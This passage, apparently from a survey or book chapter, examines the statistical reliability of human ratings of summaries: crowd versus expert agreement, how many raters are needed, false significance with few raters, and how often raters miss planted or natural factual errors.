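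Agreement among the workers was high, with alphas from 0.70 to 0.84, but Liu and colleagues kept it high by sending reminders when alpha fell below 0.70 and excluding workers who drifted too far from the others. Agreement among the specialists can't be calculated, because no two of them rated the same kind of text. It is therefore unclear why nearly four in five candidates failed to match the specialist in the entry test. Either most of them were poor raters or the one specialist's taste was unusual, and a second specialist for each kind of text would have helped to show which.

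## Repeated ratings and the number of raters needed

When one person's score is unreliable, researchers can ask several people and average their scores. Gillick and Liu used two crowd workers per summary and Fabbri and colleagues used five, and neither crowd matched the experts well. More workers might have helped if they erred in different directions, because such mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group. Adding workers does not correct an error they all share, and it makes the wrong average look more certain.

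### The Berlin experiments

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, collected enough ratings per summary to measure how quickly individual mistakes cancel out. Their earlier paper, *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (2020), covers the same summaries and compares crowd raters with experts in more detail.

The texts came from a German telephone company's forum, where customers asked questions, such as where to find their customer number, and other customers replied. Crowd workers made summaries by copying three to five sentences from the replies. Other workers then rated all 256 summaries, three workers to each. From these, Iskender and colleagues picked 50 for closer study, five from each of ten quality bands ranging from worst to best.

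Three groups rated the 50 summaries on a five-point scale:

- Crowd workers: 46 people took part, and 24 of them rated each summary. They had passed a German test and a short rating test, in which they had to score two very good and two very bad summaries much as the team's linguists had. About a third of the candidates failed the rating test.
- Laboratory participants: 71 native German speakers took part, again with 24 ratings per summary. They took no rating test, but they worked in a laboratory with an instructor on hand.
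- Experts: two master's students in linguistics rated every summary.

Every rater answered the same nine questions. The first six covered overall quality and five aspects of language, such as grammaticality and coherence. Raters saw the forum posts only for the last two questions, which were about content, so they scored overall quality without knowing whether a summary left out the best reply.

### Two experts before and after discussion

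Working separately, the two experts gave the same overall score to 27 of the 50 summaries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.23. Kappa was 0.08 for grammaticality and slightly below zero for informativeness. The experts then met, discussed every disagreement and revised their scores. Kappa for overall quality rose to 0.64.

Iskender and colleagues conclude that experts need such meetings to be reliable. But agreement reached through discussion, as in the second round of *SummEval*, isn't independent and doesn't show who was right.

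The experts' discussions seem to have settled particular cases without giving them a common standard. After discussing the first 50 summaries and writing down more detailed criteria, the same two experts separately rated 27 summaries by TextRank, the sentence-copying program from 2004. They gave the same overall score to only 6 of the 27, with a kappa of −0.04, which rose to 0.72 after another discussion. If the first meetings had given them a common standard, their independent scores for the new summaries should have agreed more. Iskender and colleagues suggest that the machine summaries were harder to judge because they read unnaturally, which may also partly explain the low agreement.

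Kappa probably understates how well the experts agreed, because it gives no credit for scores that are close but not identical. For the scores after discussion, the 2020 paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.82 for overall quality, compared with a kappa of 0.64. Neither paper reports alpha for the first round, but the experts may have ranked the summaries more similarly in that round than the kappa of 0.23 suggests.

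### From three workers to twelve

Published studies often use three raters per summary, so Iskender and colleagues tested what happens if a researcher repeats a three-worker study. For each of the 50 summaries, they averaged the scores of the first three workers to rate it, then correlated these averages with those from the original three-worker run. The correlations were between 0.50 and 0.59 for overall quality and the five aspects of language.

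Those three workers happened to arrive first, so Iskender and colleagues also drew three of the 24 at random and repeated this 100 times. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75. A researcher who runs a single study with three workers has only one such draw and can't tell where in that range its correlation falls.

Next they split the 24 ratings of each summary into two random groups of twelve and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation for overall quality averaged 0.874. The lowest was 0.63, for how useful the original posts were, and most others were around 0.8 or higher.

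The Spearman-Brown formula links results for groups of different sizes. Think of each score as the sum of two parts: what raters in general would give the summary, and one rater's personal error. Let T be the variance of the first part across summaries and E the variance of the second. Two single raters share only the first part, so the correlation between them is

r = T / (T + E)

Averaging n raters leaves T as it is and divides E by n, provided that the raters' errors are independent. The correlation between the averages of two groups of n raters is therefore T / (T + E/n). In terms of r, this is

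r_n = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Iskender and colleagues don't use this formula, but anyone can apply it to their result. Solving it for r with r_12 = 0.874 gives

r = 0.874 / (12 − 11 × 0.874) = 0.874 / 2.386 ≈ 0.37

and putting this r back into the formula gives the expected reliability for any number of workers:

| Workers per summary | Expected correlation with another group of the same size |
|---|---|
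| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 0.93 |

The first few extra workers help most. Going from one to three adds 0.27, while going from 12 to 24 adds 0.06. The predicted 0.63 for three workers is a little above the 0.50 to 0.59 that Iskender and colleagues observed with the first three. That is a reasonable match, given that the two runs used different workers and somewhat different tasks, and that the formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations, while the observed figures are rank correlations.

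Iskender and colleagues recommend about ten workers or more per summary. Ten are enough for overall quality, where they give a reliability of 0.85. By the same calculation, the two questions that required reading the source need more workers to reach 0.85, about 18 for how informative a summary is and about 41 for how useful the posts were.

The figures also depend on how the researchers picked the 50 summaries. They took equal numbers from every quality band, which made T large and raised every correlation. Most evaluations compare systems of similar quality, whose summaries differ less. The formula depends only on the ratio of T to E/n, so halving T means doubling n to keep the same reliability. If T were half as large in an ordinary study, ten workers would give a reliability of 0.74, and reaching 0.85 would take twenty.

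### Comparing the crowd with the laboratory and the experts

The crowd's and the laboratory's averages correlated very strongly on nearly every question. Working at home on a crowd platform therefore did little harm, at least for people who had passed the entry tests. Both groups matched the experts less closely. The 2020 paper gives the correlations between the crowd's averages over 24 workers and the experts' scores after discussion:

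| Question | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.83 |
| Referential clarity | 0.74 |
| Overall quality | 0.73 |
| Grammaticality | 0.71 |
| Usefulness of the summary | 0.69 |
| Focus | 0.66 |
| Informativeness | 0.62 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.58 |
| Usefulness of the posts | 0.46 |

These results are much better than the near-zero correlation in *SummEval*, but they are imprecise because they come from only 50 summaries. The 95% interval for overall quality runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.84.

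Iskender and colleagues found that beyond five to eight workers, depending on the question, adding another no longer improved the match with the experts enough to be worth the cost. The gains stop there because little random error remains in the crowd's averages. This error multiplies their correlation with the experts by the square root of the crowd's reliability. With 24 workers, the Spearman-Brown reliability is 0.93, so the factor is √0.93 ≈ 0.97. Dividing these workers' correlation of 0.73 by 0.97 gives about 0.76, the most that an unlimited number of such workers could reach against these experts. Seven workers would already reach about 0.68.

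The gap between 0.76 and 1 reflects either the experts' own error or a real difference in what the two groups value, and the Berlin data can't show which. Comparing the crowd's averages with the experts' scores from before and after their discussion would help. If the discussion corrected mistakes, the experts' scores should have moved closer to those of an independent group such as the crowd, but neither paper reports this comparison.

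A plain average worked as well as the more elaborate methods tested. The 2020 paper compared it with majority voting and two methods that give more weight to workers who seem competent. For overall quality, the average reached 0.73, majority voting 0.62, and the two weighted methods 0.70 and 0.65. The differences were not statistically significant, though majority voting was worse than averaging on all nine questions. Majority voting also discards information, because scores of 3, 3 and 5 give the same result as 3, 3 and 1.

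Ten crowd workers may not be cheaper than experts. At the Berlin rate of €1.20 per task, ten ratings of one summary cost €12. Workers took about four minutes per task, and four minutes of a linguistics student's time costs about €2 at €30 an hour. The same €12 would buy nearly six expert ratings, not counting the cost of any meetings. But the crowd experiments were much faster, usually finishing within days, while the laboratory ratings alone took 51 days.

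### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Spearman-Brown treats whatever raters have in common as the truth. If they share a mistake, it counts towards T, so the formula rewards them for it. Suppose a summary deserves a 3 because it reads smoothly but contains a serious factual error. Crowd workers give it 3.8 on average because most of them miss the error, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. The expected squared error of an average of n scores is

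bias² + variance / n

where the bias is 3.8 − 3 = 0.8 and the variance is 1.2² = 1.44. For comparison, suppose other raters are just as erratic but have no bias:

| Raters | Error with a shared bias of 0.8 | Error with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.64 + 0.48 = 1.12 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 | 0.01 |

Three unbiased raters do better than any number of biased ones, whose error never falls below 0.64. A large biased group will also look more trustworthy. With 100 biased raters, the 95% interval around the average runs from about 3.6 to 4.0, which excludes the correct score.

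*SummEval* looks like a real case of this. Its crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49, which is roughly the reliability of a single rating. By Spearman-Brown, the average of five such workers has a reliability of about 0.83. Another five workers from the same pool would have given nearly the same averages, but these would still have been almost useless for predicting the experts' scores. Averaging over articles didn't solve the problem either. Wei and Jia (2021) reanalysed the data in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* and note that the experts and the crowd agreed little even about whole systems, where each crowd average combines 500 scores, which would have removed most of the random error.

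A bias that raters share does not change a ranking if it affects every item equally. In the 2020 analysis, the Berlin crowd was slightly stricter than the experts on several questions, with a median grammaticality rating of 3.67 against the experts' 4.0. If the crowd rated every summary a third of a point lower, the order would stay the same.

A bias against one kind of summary is more serious. Ten crowd workers rated each TextRank summary, and their scores for overall quality were significantly lower than the experts'. Scores for the human-made summaries showed no such gap. Workers complained that the TextRank summaries were "unnatural" and "robotic". In a comparison of human and machine summaries, this crowd would rate the machine's further below the human ones than the experts would, and hiring more workers wouldn't change that.

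Iskender and colleagues conclude that crowd workers can replace experts for checking automatic metrics, because they found no significant difference between the metrics' correlations with the crowd and with the experts. But the test used only 27 TextRank summaries. With so few, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so the test could easily have missed a large difference.

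### Why the Berlin crowd did better than earlier ones

Crowd workers matched experts in the study by Iskender and colleagues, but not in those by Gillick and Liu or Fabbri and colleagues. Iskender and colleagues explain this difference by noting that they screened their workers, used more of them, and chose a different language and type of text. They also criticise the earlier studies for not reporting the number of workers, although Gillick and Liu did report two per summary.

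The number of workers explains little of the gap with *SummEval*. By the calculation above, using five Berlin workers instead of 24 would have lowered the correlation with the experts from 0.73 to about 0.65, which is still far from zero.

Paying attention may matter more to raters' agreement with experts than any skill the rating test measured. The test could plausibly explain the crowd's agreement, since it admitted only workers who scored four summaries roughly as the team's linguists did. However, the laboratory participants matched the experts about as well without taking it. Both groups were probably paying attention, since the laboratory participants had an instructor in the room and the 2020 analysis discarded crowd answers given in under 90 seconds.

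The task probably made the biggest difference. For six of the nine questions, the Berlin experts and workers judged the summary without seeing the source, so both groups were rating how it read. Crowd workers are known to overlook missing or false content when a text reads smoothly, and a task without the source hardly tests for this. The copied sentences also left little room for invented facts. The summaries ranged from very bad to very good, so their scores did not bunch near the top of the scale as scores did in *SummEval*.

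Summary length may also have affected agreement. The Berlin summaries averaged 63 words. When Iskender and colleagues split them at the median length, the crowd generally agreed more with the experts on the shorter ones. Agreement was also generally higher for summaries whose source posts were shorter or more readable. Informativeness was the exception, perhaps because a longer summary is more obviously informative.

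Language is the hardest of these reasons to assess because German speakers on a German platform differ from Mechanical Turk workers in so many other ways. The Berlin team changed all the conditions at once, so their results show that a crowd can agree with experts under favourable conditions, but not which condition matters. Having the Berlin workers rate English news summaries that experts had already scored would have been more informative.

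### Inconsistent assessors and system rankings

Most evaluations are meant to find the better system, and individual lapses matter less for that purpose. Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, studied the professional assessors at TAC. Like Gillick and Liu, they compared the scores each assessor gave to pairs of identical summaries, with about 60 pairs per assessor in 2011.

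Some assessors matched their own earlier scores much more closely than others did. Alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for ratings of how well a summary met the information need, and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability.

But the system rankings hardly changed when Owczarzak and colleagues removed the topics scored by the least consistent assessor. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.986, and it was 0.946 when they removed the topics scored by the two least consistent assessors. Each system's final score was an average over about 45 topics, so one inconsistent assessor had a limited effect.

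This test is rather lenient, because the new ranking reuses most of the scores in the old one. Two rankings that share five-sevenths of their data will agree closely even if all the assessors are mediocre. The test also measures only consistency, so an assessor who always overrates smooth prose would pass with a perfect alpha and stay in the data.

Inconsistency had a larger effect when Owczarzak and colleagues looked at individual summaries. They correlated each assessor's scores with ROUGE, and for readability the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.63 when they left out the least consistent assessor.

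### Small differences between systems

Averaging ratings over many texts easily identifies the better of two systems when they differ greatly in quality, but it can take an impractical number of judgements when they are close. Wei and Jia calculated the number needed, using ratings of machine translations on a scale from 0 to 100. They imagined a perfect rater who always gives a translation its correct score. Even this rater needs to see many translations, because any system does better on some sentences than on others.

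For two systems with equal spread, the standard formula is approximately

n = 26 × (standard deviation / difference)²

where n is the number of judgements per system. The 26 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference. In the 2019 translation data, the perfect rater's scores had a standard deviation of 19.27. Detecting a difference of one point therefore takes 26 × 19.27² ≈ 9,700 judgements per system, in line with Wei and Jia's estimate of at least 10,000. A difference of three points takes about 1,100. The top five Chinese-to-English systems that year were all within three points of each other.

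The same arithmetic applies to summaries. Wei and Jia estimate the standard deviation for a perfect expert in *SummEval* at 0.655 on its five-point scale. With 100 articles per system, an evaluation would reliably detect only differences of about a third of a point or more. Comparing the systems article by article reduces this threshold somewhat, because a difficult article lowers both scores, but many published improvements are smaller still.

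An automatic metric, by contrast, can score thousands of outputs for almost nothing, so its random error is tiny, but more data doesn't remove its bias. Wei and Jia tested BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an output's words with those of a reference. For translation, they found that it picked the better system about as often as 600 human judgements per system did. A researcher who can afford only 200 judgements per system would therefore pick the better one more often by using the metric.

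For summaries, Wei and Jia found no metric that came close to the experts, however few expert judgements they used. The best metrics disagreed with the *SummEval* experts about which of two systems was better in about 30% of pairs, while repeating the expert evaluation would give a different answer in only about 7%.

Wei and Jia's method defines the average human judgement as the truth, so it assumes that people have no bias. They acknowledge this and mention translation research in which metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowd workers did. If crowd workers are biased, 600 of their judgements may be less accurate than the comparison implies. BERTScore also showed a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which human ratings did not, but a precise measure with a bias can produce a statistically significant result that is wrong.

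### More raters or more texts

Suppose a researcher can pay for 300 judgements of each system. The usual plan is to have three people rate each of 100 summaries. Having one person rate each of 300 summaries instead gives a more precise comparison of the systems, because it averages out differences between texts as well as between raters.

Wei and Jia's figures for the *SummEval* crowd show the size of the effect. The standard deviation was 0.574 between summaries and 0.475 between ratings of the same summary. With m summaries and k raters for each, the variance of a system's average is

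(0.574² + 0.475² / k) / m

This comes to 0.0040 for 100 summaries with three raters each and 0.0019 for 300 summaries with one. Both plans use 300 judgements, but the second reduces the 95% margin of error from 0.12 to 0.08 of a point. It also takes no extra reading, since both plans require a rater to read a source for every judgement.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) tested this with real ratings. Crowd workers on Prolific judged summaries of 100 news articles by four systems, together with the reference summaries. Sixty workers took part in each experiment, and three of them rated each summary. Steen and Markert then drew smaller samples, some with several ratings per summary and some with one. For the same number of judgements, samples with one rating per summary matched the full results at least as well as those with several, and usually better. In simulations,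 using one rating per summary also revealed more of the real differences between systems.

The Berlin advice to use ten workers serves a different purpose from this recommendation. Ten ratings are useful when the score of each individual summary matters, for example when testing a metric summary by summary. For ranking systems, the same money is better spent on more texts. However, a study with one rating per summary can't measure agreement, as happened at TAC 2009. A researcher could measure it by having a second person rate a small share of the summaries.

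### Ratings and rankings

Steen and Markert also compared rating with ranking. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked all five summaries of an article from best to worst, with no ties. They did this separately for coherence and repetition. To measure how well a whole study would replicate, they split the data at random into halves that shared neither workers nor articles, then correlated the systems' averages in the two halves.

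| | Alpha for single summaries | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, rankings | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, rankings | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Rankings worked better than ratings for coherence, and workers needed less time to reach a given level of reliability with them. Ratings worked better for repetition. Most of the summaries had no repetition, so workers who rated them could give a 7, while workers who ranked them had to invent an order, which some complained about. Ranking is therefore a poor way to look for a fault that most summaries don't have.

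The table also shows that agreement on single summaries is a poor guide to how reliably a study compares systems. Every alpha is far below the usual standards, yet two halves of the study gave nearly the same system averages. In his dissertation, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen argues that researchers who compare systems should report this kind of consistency, because people can reasonably differ over a single text. However, the correlations of 0.91 and above make the method look more reliable than it is. They rest on only five averages, and for coherence the best and worst systems were far apart, at 1.7 points on a seven-point scale.

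### False differences when three people rate everything

Using few raters causes another problem, which a standard significance test does not detect. Suppose two systems are equally good, but individual raters mildly prefer one or the other. These preferences cancel out when averaged over everyone who might take part, but they usually don't among three particular people, each of whom repeats their preference on every article they judge.

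A t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance would produce, assumes that the judgements are independent. If three people each compare the systems on 100 articles, the 300 judgements are not independent, because each person's preferences affect 100 of them. Suppose raters' preferences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and each comparison varies by a further 2 points from article to article. A test designed to report a false difference 5% of the time would then do so about 37% of the time with three raters, and about 7% of the time with 60 raters who judge five articles each.

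More articles make this worse. With 1,000 articles and the same three raters, the test would show a significant difference between the two equal systems about three times in four. The extra articles reduce the random variation, so a difference that reflects only the three raters' tastes is more likely to be significant.

Steen and Markert found error rates of this size when they simulated studies from their own data. They made all systems equally good but kept the real variation between raters and between articles. With 100 articles, three judgements per summary and only three raters, the simulated studies showed a significant difference in about 40% of trials, eight times the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was about three percentage points above the intended 5%.

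One solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the differences between systems while allowing for raters who are strict or lenient or who favour particular systems, and for articles that suit some systems better than others. It then tests whether a difference between systems is larger than this variation would produce. The other solution is to average the judgements within each separate group of raters and articles and run a simple test on the averages. Steen and Markert had 20 such groups, each with three workers and five articles, which gave them 20 independent results.

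Neither method makes up for having too few raters. When three raters judge everything, averaging leaves a single result and nothing to test. A mixed-effects model will still run, but it is unlikely to detect a real difference. If a study that small does find a significant difference, the result may well be misleading. Steen, citing Card and colleagues, notes that significant results from underpowered studies tend to exaggerate the true difference or even reverse it.

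The simpler method also requires planning. Workers on an open platform usually take as many tasks as they like, so a few may rate summaries from every part of the study, so that all the groups share raters. Steen and Markert prevented this by letting each worker judge only one group of articles.

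## Tests with known factual errors

A researcher who already knows which summaries contain factual errors can check raters' judgements against those errors. This gives a detection rate, the share of faulty summaries that a rater flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound summaries that the rater flags. The test can also reveal a mistake that all raters share, which extra ratings and agreement statistics can't.

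Researchers can plant errors in accurate summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding a "not", or they can have people search real summaries until they think they have found every error. Searching finds natural errors rather than artificial ones, but researchers know every error they planted and don't know how many the searchers missed.

### Errors planted in summaries of long stories

For *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed raters who could check summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. In each task of their screening test, candidates saw a story and a summary with one clause highlighted, and decided whether the story supported that clause. The researchers had falsified half of the highlighted clauses by swapping names or negating statements, so a candidate who guessed would score 50%.

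Mechanical Turk workers scored 62%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. They had approval rates of at least 90% and the "Master" qualification, which Amazon gave to workers with strong records. Freelancers with professional writing experience, recruited through the hiring site Upwork, scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71.

Guessing gets half the clauses right on average, so the gap between the crowd workers' and freelancers' scores is smaller than the gap in what they knew. A rater who knows the answer for a share s of the clauses and guesses the rest has an expected score of s + (1 − s)/2. By this formula, the crowd workers knew the answer for 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%.

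The difference in accuracy also accounts for most of the difference in kappa. If each rater is right with probability p, independently of the others, two raters are both right or both wrong, and so agree, with probability p² + (1 − p)². Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (2p − 1)², or about 0.06 for the crowd workers and 0.64 for the freelancers. Both reported kappas are a little higher, perhaps because some clauses misled several raters.

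Nine freelancers took the test, and the six who scored 85% or better were hired. Krishna and colleagues don't report whether the freelancers' 90% covers all nine, or how many crowd workers took part, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty around the crowd workers' 62%. The freelancers were paid $15 an hour and were competing for further work, which gave them a good reason to read the story. The test therefore compares two ways of finding raters, and motivation may explain as much of the gap as skill does.

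### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Krishna and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring 120 summaries. Some raters gave each whole summary a single score for factual consistency. Others judged each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. Three people rated each summary under each method. For story summaries, the standard deviation between raters of the same summary averaged 18.5 points on a 100-point scale with whole-summary scores and 6.8 with clause-based scores. For summaries of biomedical articles, the averages were 11.8 and 7.3.

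Some of this improvement comes from averaging, since a rater's slip affects a score built from twenty yes-or-no decisions less than it affects a single overall score. The two methods also used different raters, and the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

These figures measure only consistency. A further test measured accuracy, using 50 altered and 50 unaltered summaries, and raters judged 93% of clauses correctly. No one judged whole summaries in this test, so it can't show that judging clauses catches more errors. Highlighting relevant passages in the story didn't improve accuracy, which was 92% even when the researchers had picked the passages by hand. Most of the raters questioned afterwards said they still needed to read the entire story.

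Judging clauses takes time, so Krishna and colleagues tried scoring each summary on a random half of its clauses. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. This shortcut works when errors are plentiful, as they were in these summaries. If a summary has only one false clause, there is a 50% chance that the rater never sees it.

### Crowd checks of news summaries

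Crowd workers have done better on short news summaries. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) paid workers $0.20 per summary to mark each sentence as correct, incorrect or unclear. Workers saw each summary sentence beside the full article, with the article sentence that shared the most words with it highlighted. One program had written that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child", but the article said this about his mother.

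Falke and colleagues had two members of their laboratory label 50 summaries, 140 sentences in all, to create a standard. They then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and combined them with a statistical model that gives reliable workers more weight. Agreement with the standard was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. The levelling off suggests that the remaining disagreement came from something other than random slips. Most summary sentences were correct, so the kappa probably rests on a small number of errors.

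Falke and colleagues had nine workers judge each summary and found errors in 8%, 26% and 25% of the summaries by three systems. The system with the fewest errors had the lowest ROUGE score.

Another test used 373 pairs of summary sentences, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect summary of the same source sentence. Crowd workers preferred the incorrect sentence in 16.1% of pairs, compared with 32.4% for the best automatic method tested. But crowd workers had also supplied the labels "correct" and "incorrect", so the 16.1% measures how often one set of workers disagreed with another. It doesn't include errors that both sets missed.

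This task was easier than the one in *LONGEVAL*. The articles averaged about 800 words, many summary sentences were largely copied from them, and each verdict combined labels from up to nine people.

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested different ways of asking Mechanical Turk workers to judge factual consistency. Four systems summarised 100 articles from each of two news collections, and three workers judged each set of summaries. Some workers rated consistency on a scale, and others picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries. In one variant, workers also scored how far apart the best and worst were. Tang and colleagues measured agreement on single summaries with alpha, and correlated the systems' scores between two halves of the data.

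| | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: halves | XSum: alpha | XSum: halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Systems make many factual errors on XSum, whose summaries are a single sentence, and every method separated the systems well. On CNN/DailyMail, errors are rarer and the systems' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02 out of 5. Choosing the best and worst summaries looks far more reliable there than rating each one.

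The design offers no way to check that advantage, because nobody knew which summaries contained errors.

 

When all four summaries are accurate, workers have to invent a difference, as they did when Steen and Markert asked them to rank summaries for repetition. A shared preference for length or smoothness could then make the two halves of their judgements match. Planting an error in one of the four summaries would have shown whether workers picked that summary as the worst.

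Tang and colleagues also asked 43 workers to repeat their judgements a week later. On the five-point scale, workers' first and second ratings differed by 0.92 points on average. Two random ratings would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the workers were more consistent than chance, but not by much for people judging the same text twice.

### Errors that careful raters missed

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used several methods to look for errors in the same summaries. Three language models each summarised 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, which averaged under 800 words. Four Mechanical Turk workers and four Upwork freelancers judged each of the 96 summaries, and a summary passed with either group if at least three of its four members accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers passed 64%.

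According to the paper's text, its authors passed 45% when they did the same task. The detailed results give 55% (53 of the 96), so the 45% may be the share they rejected.

Subbiah and colleagues then compared three more careful procedures. Three freelancers judged every sentence, and a summary failed if two of them rejected the same sentence. Separately, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed every disagreement. Other freelancers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers reviewed the errors found with GPT-4's help and discarded the false ones. They combined the rest with the errors from the other two procedures, which gave a total of 60 faulty summaries.

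| Procedure | Summaries flagged | Faulty summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 43 |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 |

All three procedures caught the same 20 of the 60 faulty summaries, and 12 others were caught by only one. The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence missed 25, even though their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would treat as proof of good labels. The Mechanical Turk workers rejected about three summaries in total, so they found at most about 5% of the faulty ones.

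The table shows no false alarms for the first two procedures because Subbiah and colleagues accepted everything those procedures flagged, whereas only the third procedure's flags were reviewed.

Many of the missed errors are obvious once pointed out. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then kills her and cuts out her heart. The summary described him as dreaming of finding love, and the sentence-by-sentence raters missed the error. In another, one man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributed both actions to the same man.

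Incomplete labels also make automatic methods look closer to human accuracy than they are. The best automatic method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faulty and sound summaries) of 67% against the sentence-by-sentence labels, close to the researchers' 69%. Against the fuller list, it had 65% and the researchers had 86%. Some of the researchers' gain was guaranteed, because the fuller list included their own findings.

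High agreement among experts needs the same caution, because it doesn't measure how many errors they all missed. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of errors in summaries of novels, two language-processing researchers reached agreement of 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the type of error.

### Confident wording

Errors may be harder to notice in confidently written text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) tested this by instructing language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers on Prolific marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

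| Tone | Contradicts or changes the source: crowd | Researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. The increase the researchers found is uncertain, because the percentages could come from counts as small as 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Cautious outputs were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But even if the true error rate were the same for every tone, the crowd would have missed more errors in the assertive texts.

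Hosking and colleagues' method of combining the crowd's labels may have lowered all the crowd's figures. They took the majority view of four workers and counted a tie as half. If each worker independently caught 30% of errors, this rule would register only about 22% of them. The rule applied to every tone, so it doesn't explain why the assertive texts did worst. The researchers also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and they don't give separate results for summaries.

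Inattention is not an obvious explanation, because workers did notice a different kind of fault. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses written for a different request, and workers rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. Workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Like the *SummEval* crowd, they seem to have let a general impression affect their scores for specific faults.

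### False alarms when errors are rare

Errors in summaries have become less common and often less obvious. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) checked 200 summaries by hand and found factual errors in 60. In *STORYSUMM*, the sentence-by-sentence raters found errors in 15 of 33 summaries by older models and 20 of 63 by newer ones. All three raters spotted the error in 9 of the 15 older summaries but only 5 of the 20 newer ones, although the two groups of models summarised different stories. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which used a language model as its main judge, found that most errors were unsupported inferences or subtle inaccuracies such as wrong dates.

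When errors are rarer, a smaller share of a rater's flags are correct, even if the rater is as good as before. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of summaries contain an error, and that a rater catches 70% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, the rater flags 35 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 35 of the 130 flagged summaries, or 27%, are faulty.

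The same rater looks very different when errors are common:

| Summaries with an error | Faulty and flagged, per 1,000 | Sound but flagged, per 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The first row matches the conditions of the *LONGEVAL* test, where half the clauses were false. A good score on that test is a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in ordinary use.

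A 5% error rate is plausible for short summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. If these errors occurred independently in each sentence, about 6% of four-sentence notes would contain at least one.

False alarms also make it harder to compare systems. The same rater would flag 16% of summaries from a system that makes errors in 10% of them, and 13% from a system that makes errors in 5%, so halving the error rate lowers the flagged share by three percentage points. By the sample-size formula given earlier for comparing two systems, a perfect rater would need about 720 summaries per system to detect this difference in error rates reliably, and the imperfect rater would need about 3,600.

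If two raters make their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a summary raises the share of correct flags from 27% to 72%, but catches only 49% of the faulty summaries. The improvement will be smaller if both raters misjudge the same difficult passages.

Checking every clause creates more chances for a false alarm. If a rater wrongly rejected 7% of correct clauses, a summary with 20 correct clauses would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. That 7% rate would fit the 93% accuracy in *LONGEVAL* if raters were as likely to reject a correct clause as to accept an incorrect one. If a clause counted as wrong only when two of three independent raters rejected it, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 25%.

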